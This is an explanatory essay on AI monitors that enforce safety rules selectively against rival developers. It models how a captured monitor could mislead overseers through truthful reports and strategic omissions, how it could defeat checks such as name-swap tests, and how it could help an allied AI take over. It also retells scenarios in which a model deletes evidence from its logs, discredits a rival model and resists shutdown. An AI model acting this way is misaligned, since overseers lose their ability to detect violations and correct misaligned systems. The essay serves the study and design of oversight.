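# Selective enforcement by AI monitors against rival AI systems and their developers

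## What is selective enforcement by an AI monitor?

Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some violators and not to others, for reasons the rule does not allow. The enforcer is usually a human institution, such as a police force, tax office or regulator. But several writers on AI policy have proposed that AI systems help enforce safety rules on AI developers, and such a system could also enforce selectively. It could report real violations by developers and AI systems that obstruct it, but not report the same violations by others.

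Suppose a treaty requires every developer to declare any training run (the long computation that produces a new AI model) above a certain size. An AI system reads power and network records from the world's large data centres and reports undeclared runs to a treaty body. It finds two such runs, at companies called Alder and Birch, but reports only Alder's. Inspectors find the run where the report said it was, and the treaty body closes the project. Nobody investigates Birch, because only the AI system has seen evidence of its run.

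A monitor is an AI system that examines data about AI development or AI behaviour and reports violations of rules. The overseers are the people or institution that receive its reports and decide on sanctions. In Birch's case, the monitor detected a violation and did not report it, which is called an omission. The monitor's precision, the share of its reports that are true, is perfect for the week, so overseers who track only precision will think the monitor is excellent. But its recall, the share of real violations that it reports, is 100% for Alder and zero for Birch.

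### The enforcement chain

Five steps lead from a violation to its penalty: observation, analysis, reporting, decision and sanction. An AI system could perform one or all of them, and how much harm it could do by being selective depends heavily on which steps it performs.

Observation is the collection of raw data, and it doesn't require AI. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a technical design for checking what a data centre is running, separates the capture of evidence from its evaluation. By default, network taps capture the evidence by copying the traffic that passes between machines. The system fixes the records in advance, draws a random sample from them, and evaluates the sample on machines with no outside connection. Because the sample is random, a monitor that receives only the sample has little control over what is examined, unlike a monitor that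 chooses its own targets.

In the analysis step, a person or an AI system determines whether a pattern of traffic at Alder is a training run or a busy day of customers using a finished model. AI is most useful at this step because the records are enormous and the difference can be subtle. The monitor then reports its finding to the overseers, who decide whether Alder broke the rule and what should follow. Finally, someone imposes the sanction, such as a fine, the loss of computer chips or the closure of a project.

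In a modest arrangement, the AI system does only the analysis and reporting, and people do the rest, including imposing any sanctions. People can check a report before they act on it, which guards against some failures, but they cannot check a report they never receive. The AI system can therefore influence which sanctions are imposed without having the power to impose them.

The AI system can enforce selectively at each step it controls. It can read Alder's records daily and Birch's once a month. It can interpret an ambiguous trace as training at one company and as ordinary use at the other. It can file one finding and withhold the other, as in the example. If it also decides on penalties, it can close one company's project and send the other a warning letter.

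### What makes enforcement selective

Selective enforcement is a different offence from fabrication, in which a monitor reports a violation that did not happen. The obvious protection against fabrication is to verify each report. The inspectors did this and confirmed that Alder's violation was real.

Selective enforcement is harder to distinguish from plain error, because both can produce the same outcome. A monitor that learned mostly from one manufacturer's chips might miss Birch's run simply because Birch uses another's. Errors should depend on how difficult the case is, while selective enforcement depends on who the violator is. In principle, one could present the same evidence twice with the names swapped and see whether the verdict changes. But a monitor could pass that test by adopting a criterion that sounds neutral and happens to fit only its rivals, so passing would be weak evidence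 of impartiality.

A monitor may also let some violations go because it has honestly set priorities, since no enforcer pursues everything. For example, a monitor with time for ten full reviews a week might review the ten largest training runs, which would let small violators escape. This is fine if the overseers know and approve of the criterion and it applies to everyone. But a legitimate priority also makes a good excuse. A monitor might truthfully say that it skipped Birch's run because it ranked eleventh, yet have argued for a limit of ten so that Birch would escape review.

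A biased monitor could enforce selectively without having aims of its own. The more serious case is a captured monitor, which serves aims other than its overseers' while appearing to do its job. A monitor could become captured if training left it misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, or if someone gave it a hidden loyalty to a company, a government or another AI system.

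A captured monitor has a reason to care who survives enforcement. Its rivals are those whose removal would help it. The most obvious is a competing developer close to building a system that could match or displace whatever the monitor favours. Safety-minded actors are less obvious rivals, but a research group that is good at finding hidden goals in AI systems threatens a monitor that has them. Other misaligned AIs are also rivals, because they have different goals and also need freedom to pursue them. Overseers want the monitor to report misaligned AIs and would be right to act on such a report, but it would not show that the monitor is on their side.

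The monitor's allies are the developers or AI systems whose survival would help it. They need not have agreed to anything, or even know that the monitor is helping them. For example, Birch's managers may believe that their undeclared run went unnoticed. The monitor might be protecting only the model that Birch is training, not the company.

### Who proposes AI-run monitoring, and why

The proposals vary a lot in how much of the chain they hand to AI. An early one appeared in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022), by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He imagined a leading company, "Magma", that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. If Magma acts, its own systems may be misaligned, but if it waits, a less careful competitor may deploy a dangerous system first. AI-run monitoring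 is one of his answers to the second risk. Magma's systems could help design ways for companies and governments to watch one another's activity without exposing more trade secrets and private data than necessary. They could also help a government or an international body enforce regulations, partly by detecting violations. He noted that this last use "brings many concerns of its own".

In a companion piece, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky adds a hypothetical agency called IAIA, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It might be a private nonprofit or a treaty body. It would track AI projects, act to censure or shut down dangerous ones, and in the extreme case recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including cyberattack or the threat of military force. It would rely mainly on its reputation for good advice to persuade governments.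 In this sketch, AI systems would help find violations, people would judge what the findings mean, and governments would supply the force.

Karnofsky says he is assuming good actors at both the company and the agency. He also suggests that the agency might share more information with cautious developers than with incautious ones, but he doesn't specify who counts as cautious. If an AI monitor supplies most of the evidence about which developers have been cautious, it greatly influences that judgment, whoever signs the recommendation.

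*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2026 post by an alignment researcher, proposes a much more ambitious version. (The researcher later heard that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.) ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI system well beyond human ability. In political theory, a night-watchman state is a minimal state that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The proposed AI would do the same between countries, stopping invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. It would also guard its own position by preventing training runs that might produce a competing superintelligence, or by auditing the competitor, possibly with close oversight of its training.

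Here the AI watchman observes, analyses, decides and enforces. If it saw one country preparing to invade another, it would issue a warning, and if the warning failed, it would destroy the weapons. People make their judgments mostly in advance. The major powers would negotiate the watchman's duties, in a document similar to the specifications companies write for how a model should behave, and would inspect its development closely enough to be satisfied that nobody had added a backdoor. A panel of people, AIs, or people assisted by AIs could later settle ambiguities, though the post also considers letting the watchman simulate such a panel itself. Amending the watchman's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers.

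The negotiated duties might be uneven. The post raises the possibility of an explicit exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to secure China's agreement, which it considers a sad compromise. This would not be selective enforcement in the sense used here, because the exception would be written into the rule, where everyone could read it. It would be selective enforcement if a watchman invented an exception of its own.

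A commenter on the post suggested that rival powers might want an AI monitor because it could be an impartial judge that is hard to sway and an impartial enforcer that would not use its surveillance for other ends. The commenter doubted the appeal of an impartial judge, since powerful states have rarely deferred to one even when they could have found one. An enforcer that did not misuse its surveillance would have a real advantage over any human agency, but a captured monitor would lack that advantage. The post largely sets that case aside by assuming that people have basically worked out how to train AIs that they can trust to be aligned. It also sketches variants with less concentrated power, such as an American and a Chinese watchman overseeing each other, or separate systems that decide on an action, verify that it falls within the rules, and carry it out.

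Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026) applies the idea to space and is unusually clear about what the AI system would have to watch. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent watchman, because a distant authority would learn of a violation far too late to prevent it. The watchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage in the new colony. It might have to monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences, and it, or a delegate it trusts, would probably audit how the colony uses its computing power. People would write the rules after long reflection, and legitimate authorities could send updates, for example after a vote. The rules could tell the watchman to be lax about unpaid taxes and extremely strict about anything that might destroy the universe. This would be honest priority-setting, because the people who write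 the rules would choose how strict the watchman is about each violation.

Both watchman proposals define a dangerous competitor by its relation to the watchman itself. In the first, the watchman prevents comparably powerful AI systems "that aren't aligned to it". In the second, it ensures that new superintelligences are either aligned to it or unable to interfere with it. This standard is harmless while the watchman is faithful to its overseers, because alignment to the watchman then amounts to alignment to the rules. But if the watchman is captured, an AI system that is loyal to humanity would fail the standard, and one that shares the watchman's hidden goals would pass. The watchman could then remove the loyal system while following its instructions exactly.

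If all the watchmen are identical, one bug compromises every colony at once, but using different watchmen raises the chance that at least one is flawed. Forethought says it would probably oppose using watchmen at all without strong guarantees that they would enforce only their narrow code.

AI 2040: Plan A is the most detailed of the proposals and the closest to present institutions. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it on 9 July. In the announcement, the plan is described as "a recommendation, not a prediction". It proposes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, with no single global regulator. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast episode on the plan, governments would remain in charge of the companies in their own countries,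 and every party to the deal could check on the others.

Hardware and human inspectors would do much of that verification. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to the plan but speaks only for himself, describes the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Monitoring equipment would show both sides what the chips were doing, and the auditors would check that nobody had tampered with the equipment. An AI monitor would have difficulty hiding an ally's undeclared training run, because the basic facts about who has which chips would not pass through an AI system.

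The scenario relies on AI judgement inside the data centres. By the mid-2030s, very large numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts would be doing research there, and people could not follow all of it. So AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything these AIs did and escalate anything suspicious to human monitors. This is the modest arrangement described earlier, in which AI systems analyse and report, and people make the decisions. Using watchers from several developers is a safeguard, but it also means that a watcher and the AI system it watches may come from direct competitors.

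One proposal in the plan shows how safety-minded actors could become easy targets. Researchers would deliberately create some genuinely misaligned AIs, under extremely controlled conditions, to learn how such systems behave. This work is valuable, but it will sometimes go wrong in small ways. A captured monitor might be able to push those researchers out without inventing violations, by promptly and accurately reporting each lapse in their containment procedures while ignoring similar lapses elsewhere.

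The division of labour in Plan A would also shift over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic commentary, expects AI enforcement to be "pretty weak" when the deal has to start and to grow significantly afterwards. It adds that the plan's stricter alternative, a nearly complete pause on AI research, would need fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance, because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be fuzzy. The analysis step would then require more judgement, which leaves more room for selection. At the end of the scenario, around 2040 and only once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, Alexander has humans give AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons while keeping control of ordinary policy. AI systems would by then also hold part of the decision and sanction steps.

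### What AI monitors watch today

No developer or government has announced an AI monitor with authority over rival developers, and there appears to be no public case of one company's monitor reporting another company to a regulator. Developers that use AI monitors mostly use them on their own agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with some independence. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends four minimum safeguards for when agents significantly automate or speed up AI development. One is that leading developers should have robust tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse computing power.

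This kind of monitor has much less opportunity to enforce rules selectively, because its overseers work for the company that owns the agents and can generally check the records, and because it cannot act against competitors. It could still favour some AI systems over others, for instance by ignoring misbehaviour by a copy of itself.

Observation is probably the step closest to being ready for use between rivals. Alexander estimates that the verification equipment in Plan A would take one to two years to develop, and says he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. The equipment would collect evidence about several competing developers at once. An AI system that analyses this evidence and decides what to tell the overseers is still only a proposal.

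## How can a monitor mislead when every report it files is true?

Overseers draw conclusions from what a monitor leaves out as well as from what it reports. When they receive a report that Alder broke a rule and nothing on Birch, they also come to believe that Birch probably didn't break it. That belief can be badly wrong even if inspectors confirm every word about Alder.

A larger version of the example shows how wrong it can be. Suppose the treaty covers six developers: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir. Each has a 30% chance of breaking the rule in a given year, independently of the others. The monitor detects 90% of violations and never files a false report.

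An honest monitor reports every violation it detects, so it reports any given developer with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The remaining 0.73 consists of 0.70 for a developer that complied and 0.03 for one that broke the rule without the monitor noticing. A developer with no report has therefore broken the rule with probability 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. The overseers' estimate at the start of the year was 30%, so they are right to feel reassured when the monitor doesn't report a developer.

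Now suppose the monitor is captured and that Birch and Cedar are its allies. It hides everything about those two and treats the other four developers as before. The monitor files nothing on Birch whatever Birch does, so the lack of a report is no evidence either way, and the probability that Birch violated stays at 30%. If the overseers think the monitor is honest, they will put that probability at 4%, which is too low by a factor of about seven. Every report the monitor files is still true, and any sanctions fall on the other four developers.

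| | Honest monitor | Monitor that protects Birch and Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall for Alder, Dogwood, Elm and Fir | 90% | 90% |
| Recall for Birch and Cedar | 90% | 0% |
| Recall over all six | 90% | 60% |
| Expected reports per year | 1.62 | 1.08 |
| Chance that Birch violated, given no report | 4% | 30% |

Inspectors can calculate precision by checking the reports alone, but to calculate recall they also need to know how many real violations there were. Checking the reports more carefully doesn't help, because an inspector can visit Alder three times and become very sure about it without learning anything about Birch.

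To detect selective enforcement, the overseers need the monitor's recall for each developer. Overall recall would not be enough, even if they knew it, because a figure of 60% could come from a mediocre monitor that misses two in five violations by every developer, or from a good one that protects two favored developers. The number of reports doesn't help much either, since the two monitors differ by about half a report a year, although statistical tests are more useful with a longer record.

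### Evidence that a sender can hide but not forge

Economists call evidence "hard" if its holder can hide it but cannot forge it. A monitor whose overseers check every report is roughly in this position. The classic result about hard evidence looks encouraging for overseers, because it shows that under certain conditions the holder gains nothing by hiding it.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about the quality of his product and whose commission rises with the quantity the buyer takes. He can conceal any of the data and be as vague as he likes, but he can't misreport, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws or because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. The buyer knows what the salesman wants, and she must respond sensibly to whatever he shows her, so she can't resolve to ignore him. Milgrom proved that in every equilibrium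 that meets these conditions, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to her decision. He suggested that games of this kind could also describe a regulated firm that chooses what to show its regulator.

Suppose product quality ranges from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and every salesman with a product below 60 stays silent. Buyers expect a silent salesman's product to be worth 30 on average. A salesman whose product is worth 50 therefore does better by revealing its quality, and so does every other silent salesman above 30. Once they do, the average among those still silent falls to 15, and everyone above 15 wants to reveal theirs. This continues until only the worst product is left, and buyers treat silence as proof that a product is the worst.

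Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always show everything, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer expecting at least as much quality as the full data would. If a report ever left her expecting more, she would overestimate quality on average, which a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy doesn't do. So no report can beat full disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, is the other classic source for the result. Milgrom says his own argument is essentially Grossman's with a slightly different notion of equilibrium.

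The proof requires a buyer who can tell that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that he has in effect assumed the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that one could drop this assumption by making the number of facts the salesman holds random and impossible to verify, but he does not work out that case.

He did work out what happens when the buyer can take in only a few facts. If the salesman has ten facts and the buyer has time for three, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows her the three most favourable. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three she saw, but she still decides without seeing them. Overseers who can review only a few cases a month would have the same difficulty with a monitor that chooses the cases. They would be worse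 off than the buyer if they didn't know how the monitor's choices were biased.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings, so fear of helping competitors can't be the reason. One of Dye's explanations is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast to release. A manager with bad news can keep quiet, and investors will confuse him with managers who have no forecast.

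Very little doubt is needed for this, as the numbers from the salesman example show. Let the firm's value again be anywhere from 0 to 100, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the manager has no forecast. When investors see no forecast, they must average over the managers who have none, whose firms are worth 50 on average, and the managers who are hiding one. The resulting cut-off is about 24. Managers with forecasts above 24 publish them, and those with lower forecasts stay silent and have their shares priced at 24. In general, if the chance of having no forecast is *u*, the cut-off as a fraction of the range is √*u*/(1 + √*u*). Because of the square root, even a small *u* has a large effect. When only one manager in a hundred has no forecast, the worst 9% of firms can still hide.

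Investors in this example are right on average. They know most silent managers are hiding something (about two-thirds of them when *u* is 10%), and they price the shares accordingly. Managers with bad news gain at the expense of those with nothing to publish, whose firms are worth 50 on average but sell for 24.

An AI monitor's silence is much easier to excuse than that of Dye's managers. With six developers, an honest monitor has nothing to report about any given developer 73% of the time, mostly because there was no violation. It also misses one violation in ten. If someone later discovers Birch's undeclared run by other means, the omission could pass as one of these misses, and a single case won't prove otherwise.

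Unlike Milgrom's buyer and Dye's investors, the overseers also may not know what the sender wants. The buyer knows that a salesman wants to sell, so she reads silence as bad news about the product. Overseers may not know that the monitor favours anyone, let alone whom. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that it is protecting two of the six developers, but have no idea which two. They should then think there is a 10% chance that it is protecting Birch. Taken by itself, the lack of a report on Birch should lead them to put the probability that Birch violated at about 7.5% (0.057/0.757), compared with 4% under full trust and 30% in reality. Their distrust would also harm innocent developers, because they would have to be equally suspicious of an innocent developer with no report.

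There is a further difference, which I think matters most for the design of monitoring, in what an innocent party can do about silence.

Milgrom's result depends on salesmen with good products showing their data. A compliant developer usually has no equivalent document to show, because a year without an undeclared run doesn't produce one. If the monitor had to prove each developer's compliance, a missing proof for Birch would look bad. As long as it only reports violations, the lack of a report on Birch looks like good news to the overseers.

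### A supervisor who sides with the supervised

A monitor has information about another party, whereas Milgrom's salesman and Dye's manager have information about their own product or firm. The monitor and the party it watches may share an interest in hiding what the monitor knows. Tirole's 1985 working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed this situation with three parties: a principal, a supervisor and an agent.

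In his example, the agent is a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive. The supervisor, a production engineer, samples them and reports how many are faulty, but he can understate the number. If the principal can see every payment among the three, the problem is easy to solve. She pays the engineer a fixed wage, so he gains nothing by lying, and bases the worker's pay on the engineer's count.

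Hidden rewards between the worker and the engineer ruin this arrangement. The worker earns more when the engineer reports fewer faults and can share the gain with the engineer, so the two do best by choosing whichever report brings in the most money. The principal then learns nothing from the report and would be better off without an engineer. Tirole notes that this total failure is special to the example. If the principal can observe some later outcome that depends on quality, she can tie the engineer's pay to it. He also expects the hidden rewards to be mostly non-monetary in practice. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that such coalitions exist. Crozier found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and that it was very hard to get information from them.

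Tirole later published a version in which the supervisor's evidence is hard, which Baliga (1999) states compactly in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*. In an illustration with invented numbers, a government wants a job done that is worth 200 to it. The contractor's cost is either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and only the contractor knows which. Without more information, the government pays 100 every time, because the contractor would refuse 60 half the time. An auditor finds proof in 90% of low-cost cases. When the cost is high, he finds nothing and can't fabricate proof.

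If the government had the proof, it would pay 60 instead of 100, so the contractor would give up to 40 to suppress it. The auditor's excuse is the same as in Dye's model, since an honest auditor also finds no proof in more than half of all cases.

Tirole's remedy is to outbid the contractor. Suppose that bribes lose half their value on the way, perhaps because the parties must disguise them, so that a bribe of 40 is worth only 20 to the auditor. The government can then get the proof by promising a bonus of 20 for it. It pays 60 + 20 = 80 instead of 100 whenever the auditor finds proof, which happens 45% of the time, and saves 9 on average. The general formula for the saving is

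saving = (chance of low cost) × (chance of proof) × (1 − *k*) × (difference in cost),

where *k* is the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the auditor. If *k* is 1, the government has to offer a bonus of 40 and saves nothing. So the auditor is only worth hiring because bribery is inefficient.

Kessler's later paper, *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000), studied a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort and found that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the evidence is hard. Baliga considers "soft" evidence, which the supervisor can make up, so a bonus for proof would tempt him to claim he had proof when he had found nothing. Baliga's solution is to ask the supervisor and the agent separately and pay neither if their answers differ. If both say that the cost is low, the supervisor gets the bonus, so he still has no reason to help the agent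 hide the low cost. The principal pays no more than she would with hard evidence.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor not to look. To prevent this, the principal widens the gap between the supervisor's wage for an empty report and the wage for one with evidence. If looking takes little effort and is likely to turn something up, the principal can ignore the problem. A monitor could likewise read Birch's records too rarely to catch anything. Strictly speaking, its reports would omit nothing, because it would never have detected the violation, and an audit of its files would find no suppressed evidence.

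### What could overseers pay an AI monitor?

Much of Tirole's model applies here. The monitor is the auditor, Birch is the contractor, and the treaty body depends on evidence that the monitor can withhold. An empty report is often honest. The bonus does not fit well, because these models assume a supervisor who wants what the principal can pay.

Suppose the overseers pay a fixed bounty for each report that inspectors confirm. An honest monitor earns 1.62 bounties a year on average, and one that protects Birch and Cedar earns 1.08, so protecting two allies costs the monitor about half a bounty a year. If it cares about money-like rewards and only slightly about Birch, a generous bounty will get it to report Birch too. But if Birch is training a model that shares the monitor's goals, the monitor might value that model's survival more than any bounty.

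There may also be no bribe for the overseers to outbid or intercept. Tirole's government saves money because bribes lose value between the contractor and the auditor. A monitor that simply wants Birch to survive gets the full benefit by staying silent. Birch doesn't have to pay it, make an agreement with it or know about it. This is at least as bad for the overseers as *k* = 1, and investigators who look for secret payments or messages will find none. Baliga's separate questioning would not help much either, because Birch would deny the violation, the monitor would report nothing, and their answers would match. The original scheme relies on the bonus to stop the supervisor colluding, so it has the same weakness as the bonus.

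It is also unclear what a bounty for an AI system would be. One candidate is reward during training, the numerical score that developers use to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. But this changes what the system tends to do and doesn't compensate it for giving something up. If the monitor sometimes reported an ally, rewarding that report would make the next one more likely and might reduce the bias. If it never reports an ally, the overseers have no such report to reward, and they can't penalise omissions they don't know about. They would only be training the monitor to file accurate reports about everyone else, which it already does.

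The overseers could instead offer more computing power or wider authority. A captured monitor may well value these because they are useful for many goals, and it could earn them by reporting its rivals. But they are also the rewards that overseers should least want to give a monitor that might be captured.

### Why a clean record is so hard to prove

If overseers can't buy full disclosure, they could try to check for themselves that Birch is clean, but this is a much larger task than confirming the report on Alder. Inspectors can confirm that report by looking for one training run in one place, whereas to clear Birch they have to rule out a run on any of its machines at any time in the year, including machines they may not know about.

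*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may have to supply a great deal of varied evidence before anyone believes that it lacks one. It can give a credible account of what a particular team is working on, but will find it very hard to show that no other team exists. It can point to its laws, and even to cases in which it enforced them, without being able to show that it isn't secretly undermining them.

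The Oxford report describes three ways in which verifiers cope:

- They start from declarations. A declared site or activity is a concrete claim that someone can check, and there are only so many of them. Without declarations, it is very difficult to tell from data on hardware use what kind of work a computer is doing, even when nobody is trying to hide it.
- They look separately for things missing from the declarations, both to find violations and to deter them.
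- They use the fact that an input such as computing power is finite. The more of it they can account for, the less is left for anything secret.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the last of these could work in a data centre. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done. Verifiers check the register, for example by re-running some of the declared work on machines that all the parties trust. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

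Suppose Birch has 10,000 chips, which provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run would need 20 million. If Birch can account for 80 million, the 7.6 million left over are too few for the run. If it can account for only 60 million, the remaining 27.6 million are enough, so the overseers have reason to investigate even if the monitor has reported nothing.

This partly restores the conditions of Milgrom's result. Everyone knows roughly how many chip-hours Birch has, so they can see when it has failed to explain some of them, and a compliant developer has a document that sets it apart. It is also harder for a captured monitor that checks the register to protect Birch, because staying silent is no longer enough. The monitor has to approve a false entry, such as one that lists 20 million hours of training as ordinary customer use, and somebody else can test that entry by re-running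 the work.

The method has serious limits. Scher and Thiergart call machines that all parties trust a "tall order" and expect this kind of verification to be difficult overall, partly because better algorithms could reduce the computing a dangerous run needs. Harack and colleagues add that the accounts would be misleading if a country made chips in secret, although money and skilled people committed to known chips are not available for secret ones. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could verify complicated properties without exposing anyone's secrets. If that system were captured, the parties would again have to trust that it had left nothing out, because the privacy that makes it attractive would also hide the evidence from them.

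## How could accurate reports against rivals help an AI take over?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power that humans can no longer take back. Selective enforcement could help bring one about by removing the companies, people and AI systems that would otherwise notice or prevent it. The overseers themselves would remove them, lawfully and on good evidence. The monitor may not be the AI that takes over, but may only be protecting another one.

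Suppose again that Alder is a rival of the monitor and Birch is an ally. The argument then has six steps:

1. Alder breaks a rule.
2. The monitor reports Alder's violation and omits a similar one by Birch.
3. The overseers confirm the report and close Alder's project.
4. Birch keeps working and picks up some of Alder's chips, engineers and customers.
5. The same thing happens to the other rivals, until nobody outside Birch can detect what Birch's model is doing or resist it.
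6. Birch's model takes power, either by force or because people hand it over bit by bit.

A biased human regulator could also close Alder and spare Birch. That outcome leads to a takeover only if Birch's model is capable enough to exploit its position and is either misaligned or secretly loyal to someone who wants power.

It is unclear whether future models will be misaligned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, misalignment could lead an AI system to provide false information, conceal undesirable actions or resist shutdown. Existing systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and the report cites an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user. It leaves open whether such incidents foreshadow more harmful behaviour, and whether current misalignment research will be enough as systems become more capable.

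It also need not be a coincidence that Birch, the developer the monitor protects, is the one training the dangerous model. If the monitor is an earlier version of Birch's model, or had similar training, the same thing may have gone wrong in both. The monitor would then protect Birch because it shares the model's goals.

### What each removal gains

Removing a rival developer frees resources. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, suggests how large the shift could be. In the scenario's "slowdown" ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors. OpenBrain gets most of their computing power, and its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.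 The five companies haven't broken any rule, but closing companies for real violations could shift computing power in the same way. Closing a developer also ends its work on a model that might have kept up with Birch's.

Safety researchers own few chips, but they may be the only people able to find out what Birch's model is doing. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers and then has five times as much alignment expertise. They question isolated copies of a model called Agent-4 about its past research and catch the copies telling contradictory lies, which gets Agent-4 shut down. A monitor that favoured Agent-4 could gain more by removing those researchers than by closing a large company, and it might need only one accurate report that some of them had taken restricted files home.

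An aligned AI at another company might be strong enough to resist Birch's model. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, relies on this kind of check in its discussion of "A-corps", corporations through which AI agents would hold assets so that the legal system could monitor them. An A-corp might behave well until it was powerful enough to pursue other aims, but the other A-corps could then check it, and the law could confiscate its assets and dissolve it. A captured monitor could undermine this check by using confiscation and dissolution against the A-corps that might stand in its ally's way.

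Other misaligned AIs compete for the same resources and may be unusually good at recognising what Birch's model is doing. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, only DeepCent-2, the Chinese counterpart of OpenBrain's most advanced model, understands that model's plans, and it would do the same in its place. DeepCent-2 bargains with the model instead of raising the alarm. Removing such an AI may therefore help Birch's model more by reducing competition for resources than by keeping its plans secret.

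### Five years with six developers

The six-developer example shows how quickly this could work. The odds are the same as before, and the monitor still hides everything about Birch and Cedar. Now suppose every report closes a developer for good and the survivors divide its chips equally.

Each of the four rivals has a 0.73 probability of staying open each year. After five years, the expected number still open is 4 × 0.73⁵, or about 0.83, while Birch and Cedar are both still open regardless of what they have done.

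| Years of enforcement | Expected rivals still open | Chance that no rival is left | Expected share of chips held by Birch and Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 2.92 | 0.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 14% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 39% | 76% |

Over the same five years, an honest monitor would close about 4.8 of the six developers, and the captured one about 3.2. Overseers worried about heavy-handed enforcement might even prefer the captured monitor.

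These figures assume that developers never become more careful and that overseers always respond with closure. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the argument is sensitive to them.

### Two AIs that judge each other

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is the published story closest to this argument. It changes *AI 2027* so that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and the misaligned Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

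After someone leaks a memo about Agent-4's behaviour, the two competitors merge under the name Elaris. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's main model, Elara-3, to evaluate each other's alignment. The Department of Energy runs isolated copies of both, so that they can't collude with other copies, and gives them the full memories and output logs of both systems. Within a week, the isolated copies carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise.

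Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers, and it is correct. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious actions and reasoning. Tampering with logs goes well beyond selective reporting. However, Agent-4 doesn't need to invent anything to attack Elara-3, because a long enough record of almost any system will contain something that looks bad.

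Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to terminate it, while Elara-3 continues under strict controls. In the following month, Elara-3 does well in further tests and American officials learn that China has pulled ahead. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

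The procedure roughly works in this story, since the more honest AI wins and its company gets the chips. The same procedure could have done great harm if Agent-4 had been more convincing. What follows is an inference, not part of the scenario.

Officials would have terminated Elara-3 and kept Agent-4. The President was choosing between merging OpenBrain into Elaris and the reverse, so he would presumably have merged Elaris into OpenBrain. Agent-4 would then have run on chips taken from the company whose model had been best able to examine it. The official evaluation concluded that a misaligned model this capable could probably resist retraining, so the mistake would also have been hard to undo.

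This outcome wouldn't have been certain. Officials also considered shutting down both models, and they had the leaked memo from human researchers. The scenario's account of China shows how much caution can help. Experts there interpret the American results with the help of Deep-1, a Chinese model that is secretly cooperating with Agent-4. Most are uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two. China still freezes its stolen copies of Agent-4 because they might sabotage its work.

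An earlier episode in the scenario shows how true evidence could be used against a developer worth keeping. NeuroMorph's model Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph responds by raising the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. Its research then helps Elaris train Elara-3 safely. Nobody closes NeuroMorph over the deaths. If a monitor had reported them and the overseers had closed the company, they would have lost the developer that was about to devote the largest share to safety, and Elara-3 might not have been aligned.

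The scenario's author argues that aligned AIs have an advantage in such contests because "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do." This advantage is smaller against a selective monitor, because all its reports describe real events and investigators won't find contradictions among them. The monitor has to lie only when somebody asks it directly about Birch.

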